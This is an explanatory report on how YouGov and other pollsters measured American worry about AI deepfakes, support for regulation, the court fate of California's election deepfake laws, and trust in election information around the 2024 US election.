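# YouGov polling on AI, deepfakes and trust in the 2024 US elections

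## How YouGov polled Americans about AI and the 2024 election

The 2024 US presidential election was the first since the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. It can be used to make deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. In 2016, much of the worry had been about fake news articles on websites. Olson (2024) noted in *Americans think AI will harm privacy and elections* that by 2024 anyone could fake a video of a candidate cheaply and easily.

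YouGov asked Americans more about AI and the 2024 election than most pollsters did. The company began surveying people online in Britain in 2000 and expanded to the United States in 2006. In 2023 and 2024, it asked how worried people were about deepfakes, whether they supported regulation, whether they thought they had seen AI-made political content, and how much they trusted election news. The surveys differ in who paid for them and whom they represent.

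### The surveys

YouGov's editorial staff run long surveys of roughly 1,000 to 1,150 adult citizens, usually over four to seven days. Two polls in August 2023, on the dangers and the morality of various uses of AI, provide a baseline from before the election year. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed in March. *Elections Ads and Info* (2024), conducted in late August, covered news and advertising, and *Importance of 2024 Election Events* (2024) began six days after the vote.

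The Daily Questions are much shorter. On most weekdays, YouGov asks a large sample of its members three topical questions. Anyone can answer on the website and watch a live count, but according to YouGov's *Methodology*, the final figures include only people who were asked the questions in a regular YouGov survey. In one of the questions for 19 September 2024, YouGov (2024) asked about labels on AI-made material in political advertisements, and 3,338 adults answered. That is about three times the usual sample, but with far less context for each answer.

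YouGov also polls for clients such as Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, which commissioned a series of polls of registered voters. Only some of them touched on AI. *Poll Finds Support for US Surgeon General Warning Label for Social Media* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) describes the series as running every two weeks until the election and reports a poll from the turn of June and July about children and phones. *Poll Indicates Broad Support for Regulating AI-Generated Media Related to Elections* (Bernard, 2024) covers the August poll and compares some of its answers with those from an earlier poll in June, but doesn't give the June poll's dates or size. *Seeing Rising Election Misinformation, Americans Say Social Media Platforms May Bear Responsibility* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2024), written days before the vote, covers the October poll, which concerned misinformation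 in general, and reports no question about AI.

The Polarization Research Lab, led by Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood, surveyed more than 2,900 people through YouGov's panel in March 2024 for a monthly series on attitudes before the election.

| Fieldwork | Survey | Respondents | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–20 and 21–27 August 2023 | YouGov, two polls | 1,000 adult citizens each | Uses of AI |
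| March 2024 | Polarization Research Lab, in Olson | More than 2,900 | AI, politics and society |
| 14–18 March 2024 | YouGov | 1,073 adult citizens | AI in general |
| June 2024 | Tech Policy Press, in Bernard | Voters, number not given | AI-made political content |
| 26–28 August 2024 | Tech Policy Press, in Bernard | 1,118 registered voters | AI-made political content |
| 27–30 August 2024 | YouGov | 1,122 adult citizens | Election news and advertising |
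| 19 September 2024 | YouGov, Daily Questions | 3,338 adults | Rules for AI-made election content |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Tech Policy Press, in Hendrix and Lennett | 1,089 voters | Election misinformation |
| 11–14 November 2024 | YouGov | 1,143 adult citizens | What decided the election |

Two figures may differ because they cover different groups, which are listed in the respondents column. Adults include people who are not citizens, and adult citizens include many who have not registered to vote. A result among registered voters can therefore differ by several points from one among all adults, even when opinion hasn't changed and the question wording is the same.

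### From panel to percentage

YouGov surveys people from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, rather than calling people at random. Any adult living in the United States can join, and the company recruits through advertising and partner websites. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), members earn 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and can exchange 25,000 points for a $15 gift card, so each card takes 25 to 50 short surveys. YouGov chooses which members to invite to each survey.

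People who sign up for surveys may not resemble people who don't. YouGov's main remedy is sample matching, which means choosing panel members who resemble, person by person, a random sample drawn from census data. The procedure, described in YouGov (2026), starts with a sampling frame, a file of records that represents the whole adult population. The core of the file is the Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, to which YouGov adds estimates of how people vote, using voter files, an exit poll and other large surveys.

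From this file YouGov draws a random sample. It first sorts the records by age, race, gender, education and voter registration, then picks at random within each group. The people behind the chosen records never get a questionnaire. Their records describe the sample that YouGov would like to have, and the next job is to find a stand-in for each of them on the panel. Suppose the draw turns up a 52-year-old Black woman with a high-school diploma who is registered to vote. YouGov looks for the panel member closest to her on all these traits together. For each trait k it measures how far apart two people are, and then adds up the distances:

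total distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here d is the distance on one trait and w is the importance YouGov gives to that trait. A very large w effectively forces an exact match. Requiring exact matches on every trait would fail, because even a huge panel won't contain an exact match for everyone when the list of traits is long.

Weighting addresses the imbalance that remains after matching. It counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. YouGov pools its matched respondents with the records in the frame and fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how likely a person with given traits is to come from the frame. People of types underrepresented in the sample get high scores. YouGov divides the scores into ten bands and weights the respondents so that each band has its proper share. It may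 then adjust again for gender, race, education, age and presidential vote. Finally, it trims the largest weights and rescales the rest so that they add up to the number of interviews.

The weights can still vary widely. In March 2024 they ranged from 0.051 to 6.535, with an average of one, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 128 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

Not every survey in the table went through all these steps. YouGov mentions sample matching in its method notes for August 2023 and March 2024, but for August and November 2024 it says only that it selected panel members "to be representative of adult U.S. citizens." It also weighted the November survey by how people had just voted, using an estimate of 48% for Kamala Harris and 50% for Donald Trump. YouGov uses a simpler method for the Daily Questions, weighting them by age, gender, race, education and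 party.

YouGov lists the assumptions that matching depends on. The matching variables must cover the same range on the panel as off it, and answers must not change abruptly as those variables change. The most important assumption is ignorability, which means that people on the panel would on average answer like people off it who have the same values on the matching variables. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many variables. But it gives computer use as an example of something it cannot match on, since everyone on an online panel has used a computer. This may hardly matter for a question about taxes, but it could matter more for one about fake videos on social media. People who spend time online may have seen more of these videos, and may feel surer of what they saw, than people of the same age and education who don't.

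### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in sampling, here at 95% confidence. For the March 2024 survey YouGov published a margin of 3.9 points, and a standard formula reproduces it:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 × design effect / n)

The number of respondents, n, was 1,073. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an answer that half the sample gives, where chance has the most room. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The design effect is the price of weighting: when a few people count for a lot, the sample behaves like a smaller one. With weights that average one, the usual approximation is one plus the square of their standard deviation, which YouGov gives as 0.855. So the design effect is 1 + 0.855² = 1.73, and

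1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.73 / 1,073) = 0.039, or 3.9 points.

Without weighting, the margin would have been 3.0 points. Weighting made the 1,073 interviews about as informative as 620 unweighted ones. For the late August 2024 survey, where the weights varied a little less, the same calculation gives the published margin of 3.8 points. The November survey had more respondents than either but also more uneven weights, and YouGov put its margin at 4.3 points.

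These margins apply to a single percentage from the whole sample. When two surveys are compared, both have sampling error, so the March and August results would need to differ by about five and a half points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Margins are also larger for subgroups. Only 155 of the March respondents were under 30, and the margin for that group was around 10 points if the design effect was the same for them as for the whole sample.

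The margin of error calculation also treats respondents as if they were randomly selected. In an opt-in panel, nobody knows the probability that a given person joins, which Gallup calls key to sampling and weighting. The margin is therefore accurate only to the extent that matching and weighting have made the sample representative. YouGov warns that the margin leaves out errors from question wording, from differences in people's willingness to take surveys, and from respondents who would rather look good than tell the truth. Weighting also can't correct for differences between respondents and the population on traits that aren't among the weights.

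### How accurate opt-in panels are

Researchers can check a survey panel's accuracy by asking questions that good government data already answer. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares answers from 29,937 adults who took the same questionnaire in 2021. Half the samples came from opt-in sources and half from panels recruited by random sampling of home addresses. On 28 benchmarks, covering topics such as health and work, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the randomly recruited panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in error averaged 11.2 points on the 25 benchmarks available for that group. Much of the error came from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who click through for the reward and tend to answer yes to everything.

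Pew hid the names of the suppliers, used simple quotas to build the opt-in samples and applied its own weights to all of them, so the study did not test YouGov's matching, and the 5.8 points cannot be read as YouGov's own error. The opt-in samples also did better than the random-recruitment panels on one political measure, turnout in the 2020 election, which they overstated by three points at most, compared with eight or nine for the panels. This fits an older judgment by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, that opt-in samples have often done well in election polling but that the evidence is less clear in other fields.

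A poll that YouGov ran with *The Economist* in December 2023 failed conspicuously. It found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% agreed when Pew repeated the question word for word on its own panel in January. YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark that the survey team had relaxed its quality checks on people under 30 to get enough of them, and that about half of that group should not have been in the sample. He added that YouGov has since tightened the checks.

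Rivers defends the method by arguing that random sampling is mostly no longer random. If about 2% of the people a pollster contacts respond, starting with a random sample guarantees little, and deliberately assembling a balanced one may be better. Some evidence also supports the method. In 2016, Pew compared nine opt-in samples with its own panel, and the best performer, ahead of Pew's panel, came from a supplier the report called "Vendor I." YouGov later disclosed that it was Vendor I. Rivers credited the result to balancing samples on political as well as demographic traits, since people who answer surveys of any kind tend to follow politics more closely than people who don't.

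The record suggests that in polls about AI and elections, large majorities are more trustworthy than small percentages or results for young people. Bogus respondents make up a few percent of a typical opt-in sample, so they are unlikely to account for a large majority. Polls that ask people whether they have seen AI-made content may also overcount those who have, because yes is an easy answer to give.

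### Questions that YouGov did not publish

YouGov ends its method notes with a count of "questions not reported." The March 2024 release on AI contains 19 questions and lists 62 more as unreported. The count is 81 for late August and 92 for YouGov's *Issue Importance* (2024), a survey of 9,025 adult citizens in September and October. The release from the week after the election contains two questions and leaves out 83.

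YouGov does not say in these notes what the missing questions were. Some may have appeared in other releases, and clients decide whether to publish the polling they paid for. YouGov may therefore have asked about topics for which no published question can be found, including whether AI affected the election result.

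## Worry about deepfakes and support for rules before the vote

More than a year before the election, deepfakes worried Americans more than any other use of AI that YouGov asked them about. In one of its two August 2023 polls, YouGov listed 15 possible uses of AI and asked people how concerned they were about each. Sixty percent were very concerned about the spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes, 55% about the spread of political propaganda, 54% about the erosion of privacy, and 53% about the manipulation of human behavior. The last three figures are so close that their order could be due to chance. At least two-thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about each item, so the share who were "very concerned" is more informative.

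In the other August poll, which was about morality, 63% said that using AI to create deepfakes in journalism is never acceptable, 59% said the same about impersonating someone's voice or appearance, and 57% said the same about creating persuasive political propaganda.

### AI's effect on politics and elections

In March 2024, YouGov asked whether AI had had a positive or negative effect on each of ten sectors. Politics had the worst ratings, with 50% saying the effect had been negative and 14% positive, while the rest said neither or weren't sure. The media came next, at 45% negative and 23% positive. In the other eight sectors, positive answers outnumbered or roughly equaled negative ones.

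Fairly similar shares of Democrats (46%), independents (50%) and Republicans (55%) called the effect on politics negative. Answers differed much more by age. The share calling the effect negative was 23% among adults under 30, 42% among those aged 30 to 44, 63% among those aged 45 to 64 and 68% among those 65 and over. Slightly more under-30s called the effect positive (27%) than negative. The true age gap may be smaller, because opt-in results for young adults are less reliable.

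In *Path to 2024* (2024), the Polarization Research Lab reported that 49.8% of respondents to its survey the same month expected AI to make elections less safe, and 50.1% expected it to make them less civil. Olson reported that 20% thought AI would make elections better. Younger, richer and non-white Americans were less likely to be worried, and the differences between the parties were again small.

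These results measure different things, even though two of them are almost exactly 50%. People can be concerned about deepfakes without expecting much damage, because even an unlikely harm would be serious if it happened. In March, when the general election campaign had barely started, YouGov asked what AI had already done to politics, while the lab asked for a forecast. Someone could reasonably be very concerned, see little harm so far and expect some by November.

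Polls by other organizations show that the figure can vary widely with the wording, even among the same respondents. Elon University's *New survey finds most Americans expect AI abuses will affect 2024 election* reports on a poll of 1,020 adults in April 2024. Its headline figure, 78%, is the share who thought at least one of three AI abuses was very or somewhat likely: manipulating social media (73%), spreading fake information, video and audio (70%), and targeting some voters to convince them not to vote (62%). When Elon asked the same people whether AI would hurt or help the election, only 39% said it would hurt, while 5% said it would help and 37% weren't sure.

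Pew found a similar drop in late August and early September, when it surveyed 9,720 adults on its randomly recruited panel. Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reports that 57% were extremely or very concerned that people trying to influence the election would use AI to spread fake or misleading information. A smaller share, 39%, said AI would be used mostly for bad purposes during the campaign, while 27% expected good and bad uses about equally. Republicans and Democrats answered both questions almost identically. Among adults 65 and over, 68% were extremely or very concerned, compared with 48% of those under 30, but all age groups were about equally likely to expect mostly bad uses.

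Worry was widespread across party lines, in both opt-in and random panels. A smaller share of people, roughly 40% to 50%, expected AI to do more harm than good in the election, and many didn't know.

### Where the worry came from

Few Americans had knowingly dealt with a political deepfake by the summer of 2023. In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared experience with AI tools and news about AI as other possible sources of the worry. They used a survey of 1,000 adults that the research firm Dynata, not YouGov, carried out in the second half of August 2023, with quotas to make the sample resemble the population.

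Most respondents (83.4%) were concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the 2024 election, with 44.6% "very" concerned and 38.8% "somewhat" concerned. The only other choices were "not concerned at all" and "don't know/not sure," so even people with mild worries had to choose "somewhat."

The researchers then used logistic regression to see which traits were associated with being concerned. An odds ratio of 1 means that people with a trait had the same odds of being concerned as people without it. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E were about as likely to be concerned as people who hadn't (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.28). People who could name the latest version of ChatGPT seemed somewhat less concerned, but the difference could have been due to chance.

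Exposure to news about AI was a better predictor of concern. Each step up a seven-point scale of how often people came across such news multiplied the odds of concern by 1.28 (1.13 to 1.46). Of seven sources of AI news, only television had a statistically significant link with concern, with an odds ratio of 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11), and the link was strongest among people 65 and over.

These effects amount to only a few percentage points because most people were already concerned. A probability of 83.4% corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.28 gives a probability of 86.5%, and multiplying them by 1.47 gives 88%. News consumption may help explain who worried, but most people with little interest in AI news were worried too.

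The survey also can't show that news caused the concern. Yan and colleagues questioned people only once, so it's equally possible that worried people paid more attention to AI news. They controlled for age and education, but other differences between heavy and light news consumers, such as interest in politics, could account for the link. People are also poor at reporting their own media use, and the researchers did not examine what television programs said about AI. The television result is the weaker of the two, since its confidence interval nearly reaches 1 and, with seven sources tested at once, one was fairly likely to look significant by chance.

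### Support for rules

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI in general before the campaign began. In August 2023, 78% told YouGov that AI should be much or somewhat more regulated. That share fell to 67% in March 2024, a larger drop than sampling error would usually produce, but only 5% wanted less regulation and 19% were not sure.

On 17 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed three laws on AI and elections. AB 2355 requires a disclosure on political advertisements generated or substantially altered with AI, according to a summary by the California Legislature. AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing certain "materially deceptive" election content with malice. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. AB 2655 required large online platforms to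 remove or label deceptive election content that users reported.

Two days later, YouGov (2024) used its Daily Questions to test three proposals that closely resembled these laws, without naming California. Labels on deceptive AI-generated material in political advertisements had 62% support, and 57% supported banning people or groups from knowingly sharing deceptive AI-generated election content in the months around an election. The most popular proposal, at 65%, would require popular websites to remove or label such content within three days of a complaint. This fits Pew's finding that 77% of adults thought technology companies had a responsibility to prevent misuse of their platforms to influence the election, while only 20% were confident that they would.

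Tech Policy Press had found much higher support three weeks earlier. Its questions drew on two US Senate bills sponsored by Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Bernard reports that 87% of registered voters backed disclosure of generative AI in political advertisements and 5% opposed it. Voters also supported banning deceptive AI-generated posts that target federal candidates (78% to 10%) and giving impersonated candidates the right to sue to have the content taken down (77% to 8%).

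| Proposal | Closest California law | YouGov, all adults | Tech Policy Press, registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on political ads | AB 2355 | 62% (deceptive AI content only) | 87% (any generative AI) |
| Ban on deceptive AI election content | AB 2839 | 57% | 78% (content targeting federal candidates) |
| Duty on websites to remove or label | AB 2655 | 65% | Not asked |
| Candidates' right to sue for removal | AB 2839 | Not asked | 77% |

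The gap is 25 points on labels and 21 on a ban. Part of it may arise because one poll surveyed registered voters and the other surveyed all adults. Registered voters tend to be older than other adults, and older people were more supportive of all three measures in the Tech Policy Press poll. But this can't be the whole explanation. If a third of American adults were unregistered and 87% of registered voters supported the same labeling rule, support among all adults would be 62% only if about 12% of unregistered adults supported it. That is hard to believe when majorities of every group in the Tech Policy Press poll supported the rule.

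Part of the 25-point gap between the two polls on labels comes from people who weren't sure. In YouGov's question, nearly a fifth of adults had no opinion, and about as many opposed the proposal. In the Tech Policy Press poll, at most 8% neither supported nor opposed disclosure. Leaving the undecided out of both polls would narrow the gap to between 16 and 19 points.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the wording. Tech Policy Press asked about disclosing any use of generative AI in political ads, whereas YouGov asked only about "deceptive" content. Other research suggests that narrower rules get less support. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen, who studied how labels affect voters, said that respondents were least supportive of requiring labels only on deceptive uses. They may have preferred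 a rule for everyone over one that requires somebody to decide what is deceptive.

Both questions about a ban used the word "deceptive," so that word can't explain the gap in support. The Tech Policy Press proposal was more specific about the wrongdoing, covering content that targeted a candidate and aimed to influence an election or raise money. YouGov's version applied to "people or groups" who knowingly shared deceptive election content, which could include ordinary users. Questions about clear wrongdoing by candidates get even more agreement. In Elon University's April poll, 93% wanted some penalty for candidates who "maliciously and intentionally" faked photos, videos or audio, and 46% favored removal from office.

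The public supported deepfake rules on all of these measures, but the 87% figure overstates support for a typical rule. About six in ten adults were in favor, and many were unsure.

### What the courts did to the California laws

Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, challenged two of the three laws in court. He had used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice in a July 2024 video in which "Harris" calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labeled it a parody, but Newsom said such videos should be illegal. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, they sued within minutes of the signing. The suit challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655 but not AB 2355, the disclosure rule for advertisements.

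On 2 October 2024, federal judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) explained that this left California without a broad ban on undisclosed fakes of candidates a month before the vote. AB 2655 was not due to take effect until January 2025, so neither law was in force on election day.

Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Requiring a platform to remove or label posts, he reasoned, treats it as their publisher, which Section 230 forbids. The order protects X and the video site Rumble, and California agreed not to enforce the law against other online services while the judgment stands. California has appealed. In its *Answering Brief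 of Appellees* (2026), filed in March for several of the challengers, Alliance Defending Freedom asks the appeals court to uphold the ruling.

AB 2839 failed on free-speech grounds. Because it restricted political speech based on content, the court applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest but found that the law went much too far. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects but not flattering ones. Its terms were also too vague, and anyone who received the content could sue for damages. The law firm Skadden noted in *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) that even satire needed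 a disclaimer saying it had been manipulated.

YouGov's question about a ban included none of these details. The 57% who supported a ban did so in principle, and many of them might have objected to a law that let any viewer sue over a joke. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Californians would have liked AB 2839 if they had read it.

Courts have continued to question such laws. In September 2026, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a judge in Montana had sided with a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new rules. Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

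### The free-speech objection

Supporters of free speech object that officials could use deepfake rules to silence their critics, and argue that the best answer to a false video is to expose it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked about this in a Morning Consult poll of 2,005 registered voters in May 2025. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that 47% put protecting free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content got through, while 37% put stopping deceptive content first. The poll also found that 81% were concerned that officials would abuse rules on AI election content to suppress criticism of themselves.

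FIRE has a stake in the answer, and later urged the appeals court to rule against California in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). Its poll also came six months after the election, so it can't show what voters thought during the campaign. But it did make people choose between two things that most of them valued, and neither side won a majority. The 2024 polls from YouGov and Tech Policy Press described rules against deception and asked whether people supported them, without mentioning a drawback.

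Two-thirds of the same voters said it would be unacceptable to use AI to make a realistic ad showing a candidate at an event the candidate never attended. Sixty percent thought sharing AI-generated content harms the electoral process more than government regulation of that content does.

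## What voters thought they saw and what they trusted

In the Tech Policy Press poll of 26–28 August 2024, 58% of registered voters reported seeing political content in their social media feeds that they believed came from generative AI. According to Bernard, the figure was 47% in June.

### Eleven points in one summer

The rise is too large to be sampling error. Bernard doesn't give the size of the June poll, but Miller and Lennett report 1,072 respondents for another poll in the series, which began on 28 June. With a June sample of about that size and YouGov's usual weighting, chance would rarely produce a change of more than 5.5 points. Even if only 200 people had answered in June, chance would rarely produce an 11-point rise.

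One explanation is that there was more AI content to see. In August, Trump shared an AI-generated image of Harris presiding over a Soviet-style convention. Swenson and Sanders (2024), in *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results*, mention other fakes showing Harris in a communist uniform and Trump in handcuffs. After the June poll, Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, which gave people a new target for such images.

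Bernard also suggests that people may have become more alert. The argument over Trump's image was in the news, and people who followed it might have started to notice AI images, or assumed they must have seen some. The poll can't separate these explanations, because it recorded what people believed about their feeds and nobody checked the feeds. It would have missed fakes that people took for real photos and counted real photos that they took for fakes.

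Researchers can get some idea of how often people misreport what they have seen by asking about things that don't exist. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), which studies misinformation among Latinos, did this in a September 2024 YouGov survey of Latino adults. Its list of false claims included several it had made up, such as a US government plan to sell Alaska back to Russia. Some respondents, though fewer than a quarter, said they had seen these claims, and 2% of the sample believed the one about Alaska.

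Bernard describes no such check in the Tech Policy Press poll. Careless yes answers would probably have inflated the June and August figures by similar amounts, so they cast more doubt on the 58% figure than on the rise.

Voters have since come to think of AI content as routine. Global Strategy Group's *What AI and Social Media Influencer Anxiety Means for Brands* (2026) found that nearly six in ten think online news and information is "often" created or influenced by AI, which is a much stronger claim than having seen some AI content.

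### Telling real from fake

Most voters thought they could recognize AI-made content. In the August poll, 12% were extremely confident that they could identify it and 55% were somewhat confident.

People had been less confident in March, when YouGov asked 1,145 adult citizens how often they thought they could tell AI-made material from the real thing. The table gives the results from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The last two columns show the shares of the youngest and oldest adults who answered "always" or "usually."

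| Material | Always or usually | Sometimes | Rarely or never | Not sure | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 33% | 30% | 20% | 16% | 57% | 20% |
| Photo | 30% | 31% | 23% | 15% | 54% | 18% |
| Video | 28% | 35% | 19% | 18% | 44% | 15% |
| Text | 27% | 35% | 21% | 17% | 42% | 16% |
| Music | 23% | 27% | 26% | 24% | 43% | 16% |

In March, about 30% thought they could always or usually recognize an AI voice, photo or video, while 67% were confident in August. The different answer options may explain most of this gap, because someone who can sometimes tell the difference might well feel "somewhat confident." Including the "sometimes" answers raises the March figures to between 61% and 63%.

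Confidence in recognizing an AI voice differed little by party but widely by age. Among adults under 30, 27% said they would always recognize one, compared with 6% of those 65 and over. As with the other age gaps in these polls, the true gap may be smaller, especially since only about 150 respondents were under 30.

People also had more confidence in their own ability to spot fakes than in other people's. *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2024) reports that in Elon University's April poll, nearly half of adults doubted their own ability to spot altered media, while about seven in ten thought most voters couldn't detect fake photos and video.

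Tests of people's ability to spot AI-made media give little support for their confidence. Bernard cites studies in which people told real from AI-made media with an average accuracy of about 50% to 60%, barely better than guessing. Younger people tended to do better, so their extra confidence may have some basis, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The studies used AI-made media from 2024 or earlier, so they are a fair comparison for polls taken that year. Today's fakes are more realistic, and people are unlikely to do better with them.

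Such tests may still understate how well people cope with what they see in their feeds. Bernard points out that the image of Harris's "convention" was more like a political cartoon than a forgery, and that people thinking of such images could reasonably feel able to tell jokes from facts. A 21-year-old student told Swenson and Sanders that the political deepfakes he had seen had "all been obvious jokes," but he worried that someone would eventually make a serious one.

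People can also mistake real material for fake. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 political images in a feed are AI-made, and someone judges 60% of the real images and 60% of the fakes correctly. That person would catch 30 fakes but also suspect 380 real images, so 93% of their suspicions would be wrong. This example exaggerates the problem, because people scrolling through a feed don't suspect four in ten real pictures. But because fakes are rare in this feed, most suspicions would be wrong even if the person suspected only 5% of the real images, which would produce about 48 false alarms compared with 30 fakes caught.

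### The liar's dividend

Politicians can exploit this suspicion. Once people know deepfakes exist, a dishonest person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump claimed that a photo of a large crowd greeting Harris at the Detroit airport was made with AI and that nobody had been there. But thousands had attended, and news organizations had filmed the event.

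YouGov appears not to have published a question on whether people believed Trump's claim about the Detroit photo. The Tech Policy Press poll began about two weeks after the claim and included a question about AI content. Voters who had seen the photo and believed Trump could have answered yes, and the poll would have counted them together with people who had seen a real deepfake.

The liar's dividend doesn't require people to believe the lie, since leaving them unsure may be enough. In USAFacts' *State of the facts 2024* (2024), 53% of American adults thought it was easy to find factual information, but only 36% thought it was easy to know whether information was true. The 36% figure isn't evidence of a liar's dividend, because people had reasons for doubt long before deepfakes.

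### AI as a source of election information

Voters could also encounter AI by asking a chatbot about the election. In YouGov's survey of 14–18 March 2024, 43% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45% did not trust it much or at all. Fewer trusted it to make unbiased decisions (31%) or ethical ones (21%).

Swenson and Sanders report more skeptical answers from a poll by the Associated Press, the research organization NORC and USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data. About two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that AI tools gave reliable, factual information. Only 8% thought chatbot results were always or often factual, and 12% said the same of search engines that use AI. The 8% leaves out people who thought chatbots were right only some of the time, so it doesn't contradict YouGov's 43%. About four in ten adults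 thought AI would make it harder to find accurate information about the election, about as many expected it to make no difference, and 16% thought it would help.

The skeptics had some evidence for their doubts. Earlier that year, election officials and AI researchers found that AI tools did poorly on basic questions, such as where to find the nearest polling place. In August, several secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most states, warned that the chatbot on the social media platform X was spreading false election information. X then changed the chatbot to direct users to a federal website first.

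Few voters seem to have relied on AI chatbots for election information, though chatbots may have misled some voters. *Election 2024 in Twelve Charts* (Lawless and Freedman, 2025) describes a University of Virginia survey of registered voters, which the research firm SSRS, not YouGov, conducted on a randomly recruited panel. After the vote, 13% said they had often or sometimes used AI tools for information about the election, and 73% said they never had. About 18% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in election information from these tools.

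In DDIA's September survey, 66% of Latino AI users trusted AI applications at least somewhat to provide accurate output, up from 60% in the spring. Over the same period, the share who used ChatGPT daily rose from 15% to 20%. DDIA asked only users about trust, and people who distrust AI are less likely to become users, so these figures can't be compared with YouGov's 43% of all adult citizens. The group of users also changed between the surveys, so the rise in trust may not reflect a change of mind.

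The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that in June, 57% of voters trusted AI not very much or not at all to provide accurate and unbiased information. The figure in YouGov's 2024 survey was 45%, but YouGov asked only about accuracy and included people who don't vote, so the difference doesn't show that trust has fallen.

### Trust in election news and advertising

People had more faith in the election news they chose for themselves than in what other people were getting. In YouGov's survey of 27–30 August 2024, 45% of adult citizens rated the election news they regularly consumed as trustworthy or very trustworthy, 34% as neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and 15% as untrustworthy. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI & Politics ‘24* (2024) reports that 57% of adults were not confident that other Americans would get accurate and trustworthy information during the election.

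YouGov also asked how much people would trust an election advertisement in five different media.

| Medium | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| Print newspapers | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| Radio | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| Social media | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| Podcasts | 9% | 47% | 44% |

Television ads were the most trusted, though only a fifth of people would trust them a lot. Ads on podcasts were trusted as little as ads on social media, even though fake images and videos are hardly a concern on podcasts, so deepfakes may not explain the low trust in social media ads. Neither this question nor the one about news mentioned AI. People have long distrusted political advertising, and the survey can't show how much AI added to that distrust.

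The same caution applies to the October Tech Policy Press poll. Hendrix and Lennett report that 65% of the 1,089 voters thought election misinformation on social media had worsened since 2020, while 12% thought it had improved. The question covered all false information, most of which people can produce without AI. Voters also had to compare the current campaign with their memory of the one in 2020.

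Most of the poll was about what social media companies should do. If the result was contested, 71% of voters wanted companies to put preventing false claims ahead of free expression. In the FIRE poll the following spring, only 37% put stopping deceptive content first. The Tech Policy Press question was likely to produce a higher figure because it was about companies rather than government rules, described a contested election and apparently had no "not sure" option. Only a third of voters said they had visited the election resources on sites such as Facebook, fewer than in June.

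In the October poll, 18% of voters said platforms should never start moderating claims that the election had been "rigged" or "stolen," and added that they believed the election was at risk. Among Republicans, 31% gave that answer.

### Confidence before and after the vote

Many Republicans' doubts disappeared within days of Trump's victory. The University of Virginia researchers interviewed 1,264 registered voters between 12 October and 4 November, and 1,217 of them again between 6 and 19 November. Both times, they asked how confident the voters were that US elections reflect the will of the people.

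| Very or somewhat confident | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55% | 95% |
| Democrats | 71% | 66% |
| All respondents | 62% | 81% |

The share of Republicans who were "very" confident rose from 10% to 61%. Almost everyone took part in both interviews, so the change can't come from sampling different people. The drop among Democrats is less certain. The survey interviewed about 550 of them each time, so the margin of error for a single percentage is about five points, the same as the drop.

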